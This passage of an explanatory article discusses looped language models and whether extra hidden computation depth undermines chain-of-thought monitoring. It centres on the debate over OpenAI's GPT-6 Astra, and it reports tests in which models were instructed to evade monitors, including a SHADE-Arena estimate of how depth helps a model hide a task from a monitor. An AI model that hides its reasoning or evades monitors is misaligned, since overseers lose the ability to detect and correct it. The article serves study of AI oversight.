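Even a model with an exit gate may not save computation in practice. Raschka notes that the released Hugging Face code for Ouro, the looped model with a cap of four iterations, runs every configured pass before selecting one for the output.

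### Counting depth between readable tokens

A repeated layer counts towards a model's depth each time it runs. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why this count matters for safety. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of sequential computation. A 100-layer model needs ten passes and must write down intermediate results nine times, which gives a monitor nine chances to notice. A 200-layer model needs five passes and writes down results only four times. The argument is the same whether the extra layers are new or repeated.

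| Model | Layers stored | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 96 |
| GLM-5.4, if it keeps GLM-5.2's stack | 78 | 106 |
| Huginn, at 32 iterations | 8 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B, at four iterations | 48 | 192 |
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | undisclosed |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so Pachocki's ratio does not give a number of layers. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but only as an illustration. Ouro, a small research model, would be deeper than Astra on those figures. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but what it achieves in those steps also depends on its size and training.

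Pachocki's statement is more informative about recurrence across tokens. If Astra passed hidden states from one token to the next, as a full-bandwidth transformer does, the depth of its computation would grow with the length of the text and soon exceed twice that of GPT-4. His statement appears to rule this out, provided he was counting such connections.

### Thresholds and unaided reasoning

Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth should cause concern. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if it performs fewer than 100,000 serial operations without writing. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so this limit would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected to this criterion and suggested a limit in the hundreds, apparently counting layers.

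Any such threshold depends on the unit. Sheffield and colleagues' formula counts the steps inside each matrix multiplication. With GPT-3's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and context of 2,048 tokens, it gives

$$96\times(4\times14+11+17)=8{,}064$$

operations, about 20 times Roger's figure. By this count, 13 passes would already exceed 100,000. A rule that companies could follow would have to specify which operations count.

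A more direct approach is to measure what models can do without writing. A model's time horizon without chain of thought is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with no written reasoning. Researchers who compared open-weight models estimated that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this horizon. If that holds, doubling the number of layers multiplies the horizon by

$$2^{\log 2/\log 1.3}\approx 6.2 .$$

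The researchers had little confidence in the exact figure because the models they compared also differed in other ways. Repeating layers would probably help less than adding new ones, since looping doesn't let a model store more knowledge.

Longer unaided reasoning may not make a model much harder to monitor. Joey Yudelson made a rough estimate using SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden task under observation. A model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor. Under the 1.3 rule, that many layers would make the model's horizon more than 100 times as long. Neither figure is reliable, but the difference suggests that a safety threshold should be based on tests of monitoring as well as on unaided reasoning.

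Unaided reasoning can also improve without extra depth. Draganover collects evidence that it improves as a model's perplexity after pre-training falls. Hashim takes Pachocki's comparison as a sign that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little in one step. That may be right, but similar depth is weak evidence for it, since a better-trained model can do more with the same number of layers.

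### The dispute over loop counts

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage, he mainly fears that developers will scale up looping until nearly all reasoning is hidden. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence and so eliminate monitorability.

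Other critics were more concerned about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had written that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Mynet writes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly discussing the technique too.

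Defenders reply that depth, rather than weight sharing, affects monitoring. A 32-layer stack that runs twice has the same depth as 64 separate layers, and its shared weights give it less freedom in what it computes. They add that nobody objected when developers added ordinary layers. Raschka also points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, so any loss of readability mainly affects the company's own monitoring.

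The defenders are right about a model with a fixed number of passes, such as GLM-5.4. The critics' stronger point is that a developer can later raise a looped model's loop count with a single setting, whereas deepening an ordinary model means training new layers. Greenblatt raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained Astra with many loops and was using only a few for now.

A model's training affects how easily a developer could increase its number of loops. Huginn could run at a wide range of depths because its training varied the number of loops. Ouro, which spent most of its training at four loops, became less accurate at eight. A developer would therefore probably have to train a model like Ouro further before more loops became useful. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by stating the range of loop counts used in Astra's training.

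The computation needed for extra passes also limits looping. Astral Codex Ten argues that, with a fixed computing budget, developers must balance extra passes against writing more tokens. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would give rivals a strong reason to copy the design. The matched comparisons described earlier showed much smaller savings at best, and favoured about two passes. But the best number may rise as training budgets grow, so loop counts may not stay low.

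The pressure towards hidden reasoning also exists without loops. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computation when it runs, so a company that wants to reduce this cost has a reason to choose the larger, less readable one.

### Astra's monitorability

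In OpenAI's tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored significantly lower at most output lengths. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the "substantial decrease" in monitorability reported in the system card, the safety document released with the model.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two reasons for the decline. Astra has more control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks, and it can solve problems with fewer written steps. The model still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

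These results come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This supports OpenAI's decision to release the model, but monitorability has still declined, which would matter most if a later model were less well behaved. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit, but did not define the limit.

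Neither of OpenAI's reasons is specific to looping. Extra depth could let Astra solve problems with fewer written steps, but so could better training. Raschka notes that in OpenAI's previous generation, Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, yet few people consider Sol much less interpretable. He concludes that shorter reasoning may simply mean that the model is more capable. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Astra was also harder to monitor at most of the output lengths OpenAI compared.

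Experiments with other recurrent designs don't settle the question. Raschka describes a full-bandwidth transformer with 1 billion parameters that wrote shorter reasoning on competition maths without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after its developers trained it to follow instructions. They also did not test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning too.

Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes". Pachocki likewise wrote that monitorability was worsening for reasons independent of architecture. Korbak was still deeply worried by the trend. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October, after the three had raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible.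 OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They dispute its account.

### Separating the causes

The November study, which Korbak also co-authored, gives architecture a larger role than either man did in September. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over what the model writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

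Both measures are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the study, models with more control over their written reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. This may explain why the study appears to conflict with OpenAI's earlier evaluation, in which reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

Astra's reported loops also arrived while OpenAI's pre-training was improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads the company's published figures as showing little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2. Better pre-training alone should help Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Looping may also have lowered the perplexity, so even a precise link between perplexity and monitorability would not show how much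 of the decline in monitorability was due to the loops.

Researchers could separate these causes by training looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data and testing both with the same monitor. If both were equally hard to monitor, the defenders would be right that weight sharing makes no difference. Running the looped model with more passes would then show how much monitorability a developer loses by raising the loop count, which is the critics' concern. Researchers can also decode a looped model's state after each pass, but this yields possible next words rather than a readable argument, so it could only partly replace a written chain of thought.
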